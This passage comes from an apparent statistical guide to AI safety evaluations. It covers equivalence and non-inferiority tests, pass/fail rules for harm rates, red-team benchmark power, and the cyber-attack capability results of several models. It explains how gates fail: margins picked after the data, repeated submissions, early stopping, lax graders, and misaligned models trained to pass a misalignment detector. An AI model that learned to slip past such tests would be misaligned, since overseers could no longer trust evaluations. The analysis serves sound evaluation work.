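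The other option is to set a threshold for how much uplift is acceptable, but few developers have explained theirs. OpenAI's 2024 study treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as concerning, but OpenAI admitted it did not know how much access to information would be dangerous. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) examines claims such as "no uplift above threshold" and finds that developers almost never publish the protocol or the reasons for the threshold. Much of this material is too sensitive to publish, so Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that independent reviewers see it in confidence. They also propose that a claim nobody outside the company can check should not count as support for a release.

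### When a null result is real evidence

A non-significant result can be strong evidence of no effect when the study is large enough. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 and 1979 that found no significant difference. Only 30 percent were large enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting even a 50 percent difference between treatments. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* looked at 43 null results that the same journal published in 2015. On average they gave strong evidence that the treatment had no effect, but the strength varied widely and was generally greater in larger studies.

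The Active Site trial is more informative than its p-value alone, because the AI group did slightly worse than the control group. The counts for the main outcome are about 2.4 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it doubled the odds of success, and about six times as likely as if it tripled them. The corresponding ratios in the table above, 1.5 and 3.5, are lower because they are based only on the result not being significant.

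Whether the interval is narrow enough depends on what size of uplift would matter. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives one of the few published reference points. Its forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The trial's upper limit of 2.62 is well below five, so the trial is good evidence against a fivefold uplift for the models and novices it tested. It is much weaker evidence against a twofold uplift, and the forecasters' figure is a judgement that nobody can check against past outbreaks.

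This reasoning uses the interval and a stated effect size, not the p-value. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends intervals and equivalence tests, among other methods, to support a claim that an effect is absent or too small to matter.

Large trials are slow and expensive, which is the best defence of relying on small ones. According to an article by one of its researchers for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of four people for more than a year. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Walsh (2024) adds in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that companies that pay for their own studies have an apparent conflict of interest, while outside researchers may not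 get access to unreleased models or to versions without safeguards.

The METR article proposes running large trials of several models about twice a year to check the cheaper benchmarks that developers run before every release. Most of the cost of a trial is fixed, so adding another model costs relatively little. But the plan assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a trial finds a problem. A developer that has published a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 3, cannot recall them to add safeguards.

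## Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An evaluator who wants to show that two models hardly differ can use an *equivalence test*. Its null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as a stated *equivalence margin*, the largest difference the evaluator considers too small to matter. The model passes only if the data are precise enough to reject this hypothesis, so a small or noisy study makes passing less likely.

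The roles of the two kinds of error are also reversed. A false positive now means passing a model that differs by the margin or more, and a significance level of 0.05 keeps the chance of that to at most about 5 percent. A false negative means failing a model whose true difference is smaller than the margin. Developers who want to avoid false negatives have to run larger studies, an incentive they lack when the gate is an ordinary test.

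### Two one-sided tests

The standard procedure comes from drug research. Donald Schuirmann described it in 1987 in a paper on whether two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream to the same extent, and Daniël Lakens wrote a practical primer for psychologists in 2017. If d is the observed difference, SE its standard error and m the margin, the steps for a large sample are:

1. Fix m before seeing the data.
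2. Test the hypothesis that the true difference is +m or more. Reject it at the 0.05 level if (m − d)/SE is above 1.645.
3. Test the hypothesis that the true difference is −m or less. Reject it if (d + m)/SE is above 1.645.
4. Declare the models equivalent only if both tests reject.

The two tests need no multiple-comparison correction because a model has to pass both. An evaluator can get the same verdict by checking that a 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each one-sided test uses a 5 percent significance level, which leaves 5 percent outside the interval on each side.

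Schuirmann compared the two one-sided tests procedure with the "power approach", in which researchers run an ordinary test with adequate power and conclude that the drugs are equivalent if the result is not significant. Under the power approach, a drug can fail over a trivial difference if the study is precise enough to make that difference significant. With two one-sided tests, greater precision makes such a drug more likely to pass.

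A *non-inferiority test* checks only whether the new model is worse than the old one by more than the allowed margin. If d is the new model's failure rate minus the old one's, the evaluator runs step 2 and skips step 3. This is usually the right test for a safety gate, because a drop in harmful answers is not a problem. An equivalence test is better when a change in either direction would be a problem. For example, an unlearned model can forget too little or too much compared with a retrained one, and a new grading model can distort results by being either more lenient or stricter than the old one.

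### Two models with the same failure rate

Suppose an old and a new model each answer 500 separate prompts, and each fails on 10 of them, or 2 percent. An ordinary test for a difference gives a p-value of 1. The developer has set a non-inferiority margin of 1 percentage point.

The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.02 × 0.98/500), or 0.89 points. The upper end of the 90 percent interval is 1.645 times that, about 1.5 points, which is above the margin, so the developer has not shown non-inferiority. The data are compatible with a new model that fails on 3.5 percent of prompts while the old one fails on 2 percent. The new model would have passed with 8 or fewer failures by the same formula, which is rough for counts this small.

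The number of prompts needed depends heavily on how good the new model really is. The table assumes the old model's true rate is 2 percent.

| New model's true failure rate | Prompts per model for 80 percent power |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 940 |
| 2.0% | 2,400 |
| 2.5% | 10,900 |
| 3.0% | no number is enough |

A model that is truly safer needs much less testing to pass. If the model is worse by exactly the margin, it has about a 5 percent chance of passing, however many prompts the developer runs. Showing equivalence when both rates are 2 percent would take about 3,400 prompts per model, because the interval has to lie within the margin in both directions.

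Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed, because only prompts on which exactly one model fails affect the uncertainty. If the models disagree on 2 percent of prompts and are equally safe, about 1,240 prompts are enough for a non-inferiority test.

### Equivalent overall but not on each benchmark

A *scaffold* is software that calls a model several times, or gives it tools, to complete a task. Most safety benchmarks test the bare model, so developers need to know whether the scores still hold when the model is used with a scaffold. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four benchmarks, without a scaffold and with each of three, and scored 60,112 answers. ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. Map-reduce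 splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

Gringras registered an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points before collecting the data. Across all benchmarks combined, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, with 90 percent intervals of −1.2 to −0.3 and −1.4 to −0.3. Both differences were statistically significant, and both passed the equivalence test, because the data show an effect that is not zero but is smaller than 2 points. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points and failed the equivalence test.

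The results for single benchmarks look quite different. The table gives the change in percentage points, with 90 percent intervals. Positive numbers are improvements, and equivalent results are in bold.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | **−0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3)** | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
| Sycophancy (flattering the user's opinion) | **+0.3 (−1.1 to +1.7)** | +2.1 (+0.9 to +3.3) | +0.2 (−1.5 to +2.1) |
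| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | **+0.6 (−0.1 to +1.3)** | +4.1 (+3.2 to +5.1) | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusing the right requests) | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | **−0.5 (−1.2 to +0.3)** | +6.7 (+5.0 to +8.4) |

Only 4 of the 12 comparisons were equivalent. The multi-agent scaffold passed overall because its loss on BBQ nearly cancelled its gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy. Its effect also varied by model, with the overall score rising by 3.8 points for Llama 4 and falling by 3.9 for GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2. The average therefore gives little assurance to a developer who deploys one of these models for one purpose.

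The 0.2-point change for map-reduce on sycophancy is far from significant, but Gringras could not call it equivalent because the interval reaches 2.1, which an ordinary test would have missed. The same interval does show non-inferiority, because its lower end is −1.5. Of the 12 comparisons, 8 pass the non-inferiority test, twice as many as pass the equivalence test, because a scaffold can't fail it by making answers safer.

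Even when a system clearly fails, the cause needs checking. On BBQ, the multi-agent scaffold's accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent on questions where the passage gives the answer, and rose from 96.8 to 98.6 percent on questions where the right response is that nobody can tell. The critic seems to have made the models too cautious, though most people would take a lower score on a bias benchmark to mean more bias.

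### The same score with different answers

Developers most often claim equivalence for compressed models, which are cheaper to run because they store their weights at lower precision. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that compression had done little or no damage, taken from research papers, model cards and vendors' documents. None stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a measured result. None came with question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim, so outsiders could not run an equivalence test.

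Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. With a margin of 2 points, 121 showed equivalence and 390 showed a significant difference, including 11 that showed both, like the two scaffolds. In the other 1,207 cases, or 71 percent, the evaluation was too small to show either. Someone who treated every non-significant result as a pass would have accepted all 1,207.

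The number of questions needed depends on how often the two models disagree, and not on how hard the questions are. Singh's formula is

n = p × ((1.645 + 0.842)/m)²,

where p is the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right. On MMLU, a broad exam, the typical disagreement was 14 percent, which gives 2,164 questions for a margin of 2 points. GPQA is harder, but the disagreement was under 5 percent, and about 750 questions are enough. Singh describes these as the numbers for 80 percent power in an equivalence test. They give that power only for non-inferiority. When the true difference is zero, an equivalence test with 2,164 MMLU questions has about 60 percent power, and it would take about 3,000 questions to reach 80.

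In 145 of the comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, yet in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, compression changed 34 of 198 answers from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right. These benchmarks measure ability, but the same can happen with harmful answers. An update could fix ten dangerous failures and introduce ten new ones, and a test of the failure rate would pass it even if the new failures were much worse.

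### Margins taken from the data

The procedure works only if the evaluator fixes the margin before seeing the results, because any study, however small, passes if the margin is wide enough. In the example with 500 prompts, a developer who saw an upper limit of 1.46 points and then chose a margin of 1.5 would pass.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, calculated margins in this way and said so. They studied what happens when a newer version of a language model takes over grading research proposals. In one experiment, they gave both versions the same extra facts about each proposal to see whether their scores would move closer together. The extra facts changed the gap by 0.06 standard deviations, and the smallest margin that the result could pass was 0.143. Zhang and Yang call such figures "exclusion bounds", meaning that the data rule out effects at least that large,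 and state that these are not declarations of equivalence. For another result, with a bound of 0.427, they advise readers to treat the experiment as inconclusive.

An exclusion bound is useful and gives much the same information as the end of a confidence interval, but calling it a margin would be a mistake. Singh made a version of this mistake when the audit, for a time, used the largest difference each source had reported as that source's margin. This raised the number of claims with too few questions from one to five, which fell to four when Singh dropped a claim about a measure that did not fit the method. Singh later withdrew the analysis because a measured result is not a standard that anyone had set. With the registered margin of 2 points, one claim out of 11 had too few questions, and even that result depended on an assumed rate of disagreement.

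Fixing the margin in advance does not help if the test uses the wrong sample. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether encouraging models to reason for longer helps them solve puzzles that require many exact steps. It raised accuracy by only about 1 point, which they found equivalent to no change with a margin of 5 points. But the test used three runs per condition, all on the same puzzles and with the models' sampling randomness switched off. The runs differed only because of small irregularities in the computers, so the test shows that the result repeats on the same puzzles, but not whether it would hold on new ones.

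Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and call the claim "suggestive". They could not run the better test, which compares the two conditions puzzle by puzzle, because they had not kept each puzzle's results linked across conditions. Their conclusion is probably still right. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 28.3 to 29.1 percent. Even with only 1,000 independent puzzles per condition, the upper end of the 90 percent interval for the increase would be about 4 points, which is within the margin.

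### Poor measurement makes models look alike

A careless grader often helps a model pass an equivalence or non-inferiority test. Suppose the true failure rates are 2 and 4 percent, and the grader misses half of all failures. The measured rates are then 1 and 2 percent, so the difference shrinks from 2 points to 1. In an ordinary test, a careless grader makes a difference harder to find, so a researcher who hopes to find one has a reason to fix the grader.

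One of the graders in Zhang and Yang's study, Mistral-Small 3.2, was much worse than that. It wrote specific comments on each proposal but gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. With that grader, almost any two sets of proposals would look equivalent. An evaluator can guard against this by including a model that is known to be worse and checking that the test fails it. In Gringras's study, map-reduce unintentionally provided this check, since its large losses show that the benchmarks could detect a real change in scores.

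Both models also have to be tested under the same conditions. When Gringras gave models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3 to 99.2 percent on BBQ and from 33.7 to 53.3 percent on sycophancy. The scoring method changed along with the format, so these gaps do not mean that the models became safer. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting a final answer from a model's text, measured accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23 to 57 percent. These differences are all larger than 2 points, so a 2-point margin means little unless everything except the model stays the same.

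### Who should set the margin

The margin is the amount of extra harm considered acceptable, which statistics cannot determine. Gringras justifies a margin of 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model, and as smaller than the spread between models on any of the benchmarks. The first is the right kind of reason, though it is a judgement that others may not share. The second is weaker because, if some models on the market are dangerous, the spread between models is a poor guide to what anyone should accept.

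The choice of margin can decide whether a test finds equivalence. Based on Gringras's published intervals, 1 of 12 comparisons is equivalent with a margin of 1 point, 4 with 2 points, 5 with 3 and 6 with 5. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated how closely ten models' answers matched reference answers from experts. Eight of the models had scores within a range of 2.9 points, so with a margin of 5 points a pair could fail only if the data were too imprecise. All 28 pairs among the eight were equivalent with that margin, but only 24 were with a margin of 3.

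Under international guidelines for drug trials from 1998, the margin should be smaller than the benefit that earlier trials have shown for the existing drug, since otherwise a useless new drug could pass. For AI, the equivalent limit would be the benefit of existing safeguards. If safety training cut a model's harmful answers from 12 to 2 percent, a model with no safety training could pass with a margin wider than 10 points, and even with a margin of 1 point, a model could pass after losing nearly a tenth of the benefit. This principle rules out the largest margins but doesn't determine which smaller one to use.

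How strict a margin is also depends on the old model's failure rate. If the old model fails on 2 percent of dangerous requests, a margin of 1 point allows the rate to rise by almost half, or nearly 10,000 more harmful answers per million such requests. An evaluator could instead set the margin as a ratio, for example by requiring the new rate to be less than 1.25 times the old one. If both models fail 2 percent of the time, showing this would take about 12,000 prompts per model, five times as many as for the 1-point margin.

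Developers have a case for setting their own margins, since they know how people will use a model and what each benchmark measures. A single margin imposed by a regulator on every benchmark would be arbitrary, because a 2-point increase in sycophancy is not comparable to a 2-point increase in help with weapons. But developers benefit from a wide margin because the model passes more easily and the test costs less, since doubling the margin cuts the number of prompts needed to a quarter. The people who would bear the extra harm don't benefit. It therefore seems reasonable for developers to propose a margin with their reasons, and for someone with no stake in the release to approve it before the test. Publishing the full interval would also let readers apply their own margins.

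Whoever sets the margin should also choose one original model to compare every release with. If each release instead only has to be less than 1 percentage point worse than the one before, five releases in a row can pass while the failure rate rises from 2 to almost 7 percent.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a comparison of this kind. A developer that signs the code can skip some work on a given risk, including external evaluation, if it can treat its new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with acceptable risks. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The code also lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.

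This is in effect a non-inferiority requirement without a stated margin, because it uses the words "negligible", "minor" and "materially" where a test would need a number. The phrase "margin of error" normally refers to uncertainty in a measurement, not to an acceptable difference, so a developer could take the requirement to mean that the two scores need only be indistinguishable. A benchmark with few questions would then make the requirement easier to meet, which is the same flaw that the ordinary significance test has. The word "negligible" suggests instead that the benchmark must be precise enough for the uncertainty not to matter.

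Besides the benchmark condition, the provision requires that the developer have no reason to expect new ways for the model to cause harm, and know of no differences between the models that would likely increase the risk. To meet the benchmark condition convincingly, a developer could state a margin beforehand and show that the upper end of the interval lies below it.

### Margins for whole distributions

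A single margin is enough for a failure rate, which is one number. But many of the quantities that evaluators compare are distributions, such as harm scores or the truth ratios in TOFU, and two distributions can have the same average but differ in other ways. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer version of Google's Gemma model graded proposals 0.11 standard deviations more strictly on average than the older one. But it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations on the average would allow this change, even though the newer version grades weak and strong proposals very differently from the older one.

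An evaluator can instead set the margin on a distance. For unlearning, the null hypothesis might be that the KS distance between the unlearned and retrained models is at least 0.10. The unlearned model then passes only if there is enough evidence that the distance is smaller. The test in which Ribero and colleagues allowed a small difference did not require such evidence, because its null hypothesis was still that the models were within the allowance.

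Rejecting the reversed hypothesis takes much more data here than for a single rate, because the evaluator has to bound the gap between the two curves at every point at once, without knowing where it is widest. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a simple, cautious bound. With 400 independent questions, a model's observed curve has at least a 97.5 percent chance of being within 0.074 of its true curve everywhere. Adding the allowances for two models gives 0.148. Even if the two observed curves matched perfectly, the evaluator could conclude only that the true distance is at most about 0.15, which is not enough to establish a margin of 0.10. For the share of questions below one truth ratio chosen in advance, the same 400 questions would give an upper limit of 0.06 or less. More refined methods would reduce the difference between these two limits, but they are harder to apply correctly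 because the behaviour of the widest gap depends on the shape of both distributions.

The margin is also harder to set for a KS distance than for a failure rate. A failure rate counts events people care about, while a KS distance of 0.10 could reflect a slight shift in every answer or perfect recall of a tenth of them. The evaluator could base the margin on the distances between several retrained models, as long as they set it before testing the unlearned model.

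A developer can also choose several simple quantities, each with its own margin, and require the model to pass on all of them. For Gemma these could be the average changes for weak, middling and strong proposals. The developer doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, but the model is less likely to pass. A model with an 80 percent chance of passing each of 12 independent tests has a 7 percent chance of passing them all. In the example with 2 percent failure rates, the developer would need about 5,500 prompts per model for each test, instead of 2,400, to raise the chance of passing all 12 to 80 percent.

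## Designing a pass/fail rule

A non-inferiority test can show only that a new model is not much worse than an old one. A developer may instead want to set an absolute limit on harmful answers, such as no more than 1 percent of dangerous requests. The developer then needs to test only one model, but still has to decide what to do when the data don't clearly show whether the model's true rate is within the limit.

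### Two gates for a 1 percent limit

Two rules can enforce the same limit in opposite ways:

- Rule A: block the model only if its harm rate is significantly above 1 percent.
- Rule B: release the model only if the 95 percent upper bound on its harm rate is below 1 percent. (This is a one-sided bound, with all of the 5 percent error above it.)

Suppose a model gives 3 harmful answers to 150 requests. A model with a true rate of 1 percent would give 3 or more about 19 percent of the time, so the p-value is 0.19 and the model passes rule A. The upper bound is about 5.1 percent, so it fails rule B. No result on 150 requests could satisfy rule B, because even a run with no harmful answers has an upper bound of 2 percent.

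A model with harm rate p gives n harmless answers in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.01, this first falls below 0.05 at n = 299, so rule B needs at least 299 requests, all with harmless answers. A developer who wants to allow for one harmful answer has to plan a test of at least 473 requests, or 628 to allow for two and 773 to allow for three.

The table shows how often each rule releases a model after 299 requests. Rule A blocks a model that gives seven or more harmful answers, and rule B blocks a model that gives one or more.

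| True harm rate | Released under rule A | Released under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 99.9% | 22% |
| 1% | 97% | 5% |
| 2% | 61% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

Rule A misses most models whose rate of harmful answers is twice the limit, and with only 150 requests it would pass 82 percent of them. Rule B fails more than three quarters of models whose rate is half the limit. A developer can reduce these false alarms by testing more. With 1,941 requests and up to 12 harmful answers allowed, a model with a rate of 0.5 percent passes 82 percent of the time, and one at the limit still passes no more than 5 percent of the time.

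Rule A makes sense when wrongly blocking a model is worse than wrongly releasing one, as it might be for a filter against jokes in poor taste. For dangerous requests, wrongly releasing a model is usually worse. Both rules are weaker if the grader misses harmful answers. If it misses half of them, 299 clean results rule out only true rates of harmful answers above about 2 percent.

### What harm benchmarks can show

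In July 2026, Bandana Kaur of the security company APIsec's research lab published *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, an audit of eight safety benchmarks. Kaur distinguishes detecting a difference between two models from bounding one model's harm rate, two tasks that developers often confuse. Detecting a difference takes far more data. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided test.

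The table shows four of the eight. The last column gives the upper bound if a model produced no harmful answers.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Upper bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 1.19% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 0.14% |

None of the eight reaches 80 percent power, but seven have the 299 prompts that rule B requires. A clean run on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, is therefore good evidence that a model's rate on such requests is below 1 percent, although the same benchmark would usually fail to show that a new model had halved the old one's rate. (XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that models tend to refuse, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so those two rows illustrate only what a benchmark of that size could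 do.)

The power figures apply when the two models' results are independent. If both models answer the same prompts and the new one fails only where the old one also fails, about 1,340 prompts would be enough, still more than AdvBench and HarmBench contain combined.

The bounds assume that the prompts are independent. If the prompts are positively correlated, the bounds are too tight, and an unsafe model can pass too easily. Such correlation is likely when benchmark authors write many versions of one request, as they often do. If AdvBench's prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect would be 1.9, and the 520 prompts would provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, too few for rule B. Kaur calls this conversion a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

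Evaluators also have to say what they counted. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 gave four failures in 328 prompts, and Kaur calculates a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the failure rate. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt and counted a prompt as a failure if any answer was worse than a standard refusal. Users receive single answers, but readers can't calculate the failure rate per answer from the published figures. In nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials.

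Even a precise bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the user queries. Most of those users were not attempting anything harmful, so the comparison does not show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

### Rare harms

Both tasks get harder as the harm gets rarer, roughly in proportion.

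| Harm rate | Clean trials to bound it | Prompts per model to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 3,679 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 37,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 371,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | about 3.7 million |

Kaur assumes an evaluator could run at most 100,000 independent trials. That is too few to compare two models that give harmful answers 0.01 percent of the time, or to bound a single model's rate if it is 0.001 percent. A program could generate millions of prompts, but most would be variations on the same few ideas, so they would not be independent. Nobody has good estimates of how often models would help with, say, a biological weapon, and Kaur does not claim that any particular harm is this rare. But one harmful answer in 100,000 could matter a great deal if the harm were large enough.

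A run with no failures can also be weaker evidence than a single failure. Suppose a model's true failure rate is either 0.1 percent or 0.05 percent. No failures in 520 prompts favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, while one failure favours the higher rate by 1.5 to 1. If the possible rates are instead 1 percent and 0.5 percent, no failures favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Even one failure then favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a model with a 1 percent rate would fail about five times on average.

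For rare harms, an evaluator may learn more from a skilled attacker than from a longer list of prompts. Suppose a team of attackers succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed campaign then favours safety by 9 to 1, as much as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a rate of 0.1 percent. These success rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, an evaluator would have the team attack a model known to have the dangerous ability. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes hundreds of prompts, because the attackers choose each prompt based on the last answer.

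### When one success is enough

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do something at all may not need a significance test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, NIST concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. That inference is sound if the success was real and not due to, for example, a scoring error or a leaked solution. But if a rule limits how often a model gives harmful answers, for example to 1 percent, one harmful answer does not show that the model exceeds the limit.

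Comparing models' abilities is harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In a later round, described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. By *Fisher's exact test*, chance alone would divide the eight successes at least this unevenly between the two models about 17 percent of the time, so the difference is not significant. With ten attempts each, a model would need eight successes to do significantly better than one with two.

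The comparison also mixes two rounds of testing. GPT-5.5 succeeded 3 times in the later round, and using that result raises the p-value to about 0.37. The finding that both models could carry out the attack holds with either p-value, but a gate that required a significant difference from an older model would not take it into account.

Some differences are obvious without a test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulation that both Astra models solved in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, a split this complete between it and GPT-6.2 Astra would occur by chance only 1 time in 455.

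Failures are much less conclusive than successes in tests this small. A model that fails all ten trials could still have a true success rate of up to 26 percent, by the 95 percent bound that rule B uses.

### Repeated attempts

A gate that is reliable for a single model can fail when a developer submits many. Suppose a test catches a bad model 80 percent of the time, and a developer submits ten bad candidates whose results are independent. The test catches all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so there is an 89 percent chance that at least one passes. Rule B also weakens with repeated submissions. If ten models are exactly at the limit and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one passes.

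How strongly a pass suggests that a model is aligned depends on how the developer obtained it. A post on the Alignment Forum, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives an example in which 10 percent of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one with the intended goals. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea at random, a model that passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, however many failed before it. If the developer instead trains a model to pass, and misaligned models can easily learn to pass, the chance stays near 10 percent.

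A model that passes after several retries is no worse than one that passed first time, as long as each attempt is a fresh random draw. A commenter on the post objects that the alignment ideas a developer tries may succeed or fail together. If alignment is so hard that none of them works, a developer who keeps trying will eventually release a misaligned model. Real developers also learn from each failure, which puts them somewhere between random retrying and training on the test. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are worth training on and others are better kept out of training, because the measures left out determine how well the developer can measure alignment afterwards.

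Fresh test data prevents developers from adjusting a model to questions they have already seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme NIST started in July 2026 that tests models on datasets their developers cannot access. But even with new questions for each candidate, testing more bad candidates raises the chance that at least one passes. If ten independent bad candidates each had a 20 percent chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass would be 89 percent. Requiring every candidate that passes to pass a second, independent test with the same error rate would cut this to about 34 percent. The reduction would be smaller if both tests shared a weakness that let the same bad models through.

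A developer can also set the number of attempts in advance and apply a Bonferroni correction. For ten candidates, this lowers the error allowed for each to 0.5 percent and raises the number of clean trials that rule B requires from 299 to 528. The count has to include abandoned candidates, and an outsider can check this only if the developer registers each candidate before testing it.

### Looking at the results early

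The same problem arises with a single model if the evaluator can stop whenever the results look good. Suppose the evaluator applies rule B after 299, 473, 628, 773 and 913 requests, allowing zero, one, two, three and four harmful answers respectively, and releases the model the first time it passes. A model exactly at the 1 percent limit has about a 5 percent chance of passing each check on its own, but a 12 percent chance of passing at least one. If the evaluator could keep checking indefinitely, the model would eventually pass.

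The simplest remedy is to fix the number of requests beforehand and look once. *Sequential tests*, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, allow the evaluator to look after every answer. One version for the 1 percent limit works as follows:

1. Before the test, choose a lower rate that a good model might have, such as 0.5 percent.
2. Start with a score of 1.
3. After each harmless answer, multiply the score by 0.995/0.99, which is how much likelier that answer is at 0.5 percent than at 1 percent. After each harmful answer, multiply it by 0.005/0.01, which halves it.
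4. Release the model if the score ever reaches 20.

For a model at the limit, the expected score stays at 1 because the small gains from harmless answers balance the losses from harmful ones. For a worse model, the expected score falls. A score that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the error rate stays at or below 5 percent however often the evaluator checks the score.

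The drawback is that a model with no harmful answers needs 595 requests instead of 299, and each harmful answer adds about 138. A model with a true rate of 0.5 percent would need roughly 1,900 requests on average, close to the 1,941 in the fixed plan above, and much better models would finish sooner. An evaluator can also stop testing a model at any point without raising the risk of a false pass, but restarting with a score of 1 would count as a new attempt.

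### Weighing the costs of both errors

Rule B limits false passes to 5 percent whether the harm would be an insult or an epidemic. A rule based on expected loss takes the severity of the harm into account. The expected loss from releasing a model is the probability that it is unsafe times the loss from releasing an unsafe model. The expected loss from holding it back is the probability that it is safe times the loss from an unnecessary delay. The developer releases the model when the expected loss from release is smaller.

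Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Releasing a model is then justified only if the odds that it is unsafe are below 1 to 100. Kaur works through a simplified case in which an unsafe model gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time and a safe one 0.5 percent. An evaluator who starts with even odds needs to see 915 harmless answers in a row before releasing the model. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the evaluator needs to see 9,204.

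Those numbers depend on judgements that people will dispute. If releasing an unsafe model is only 10 times as bad as a delay, 458 harmless answers are enough. If it is 100 times as bad but the developer starts out 90 percent sure that the model is safe, 478 are enough. A developer who wants to release a model can usually find plausible values for the starting probability and this ratio that permit it.

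The costs are hard to estimate. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose common minimum thresholds for misuse, calculated from expected harm, which is the number of attacks times the chance that each succeeds times the damage from a success. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their other inputs, such as how many more attacks a model would enable, as illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

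A fixed rule still implies these judgements. In Kaur's simplified case, 299 harmless answers favour the safe rate by about 4.5 to 1. A developer who starts with even odds and releases the model at that point is acting as if an unsafe release were at most 4.5 times as bad as a delay. Few people would choose that ratio for a weapons risk if asked directly.

### Bayesian estimates

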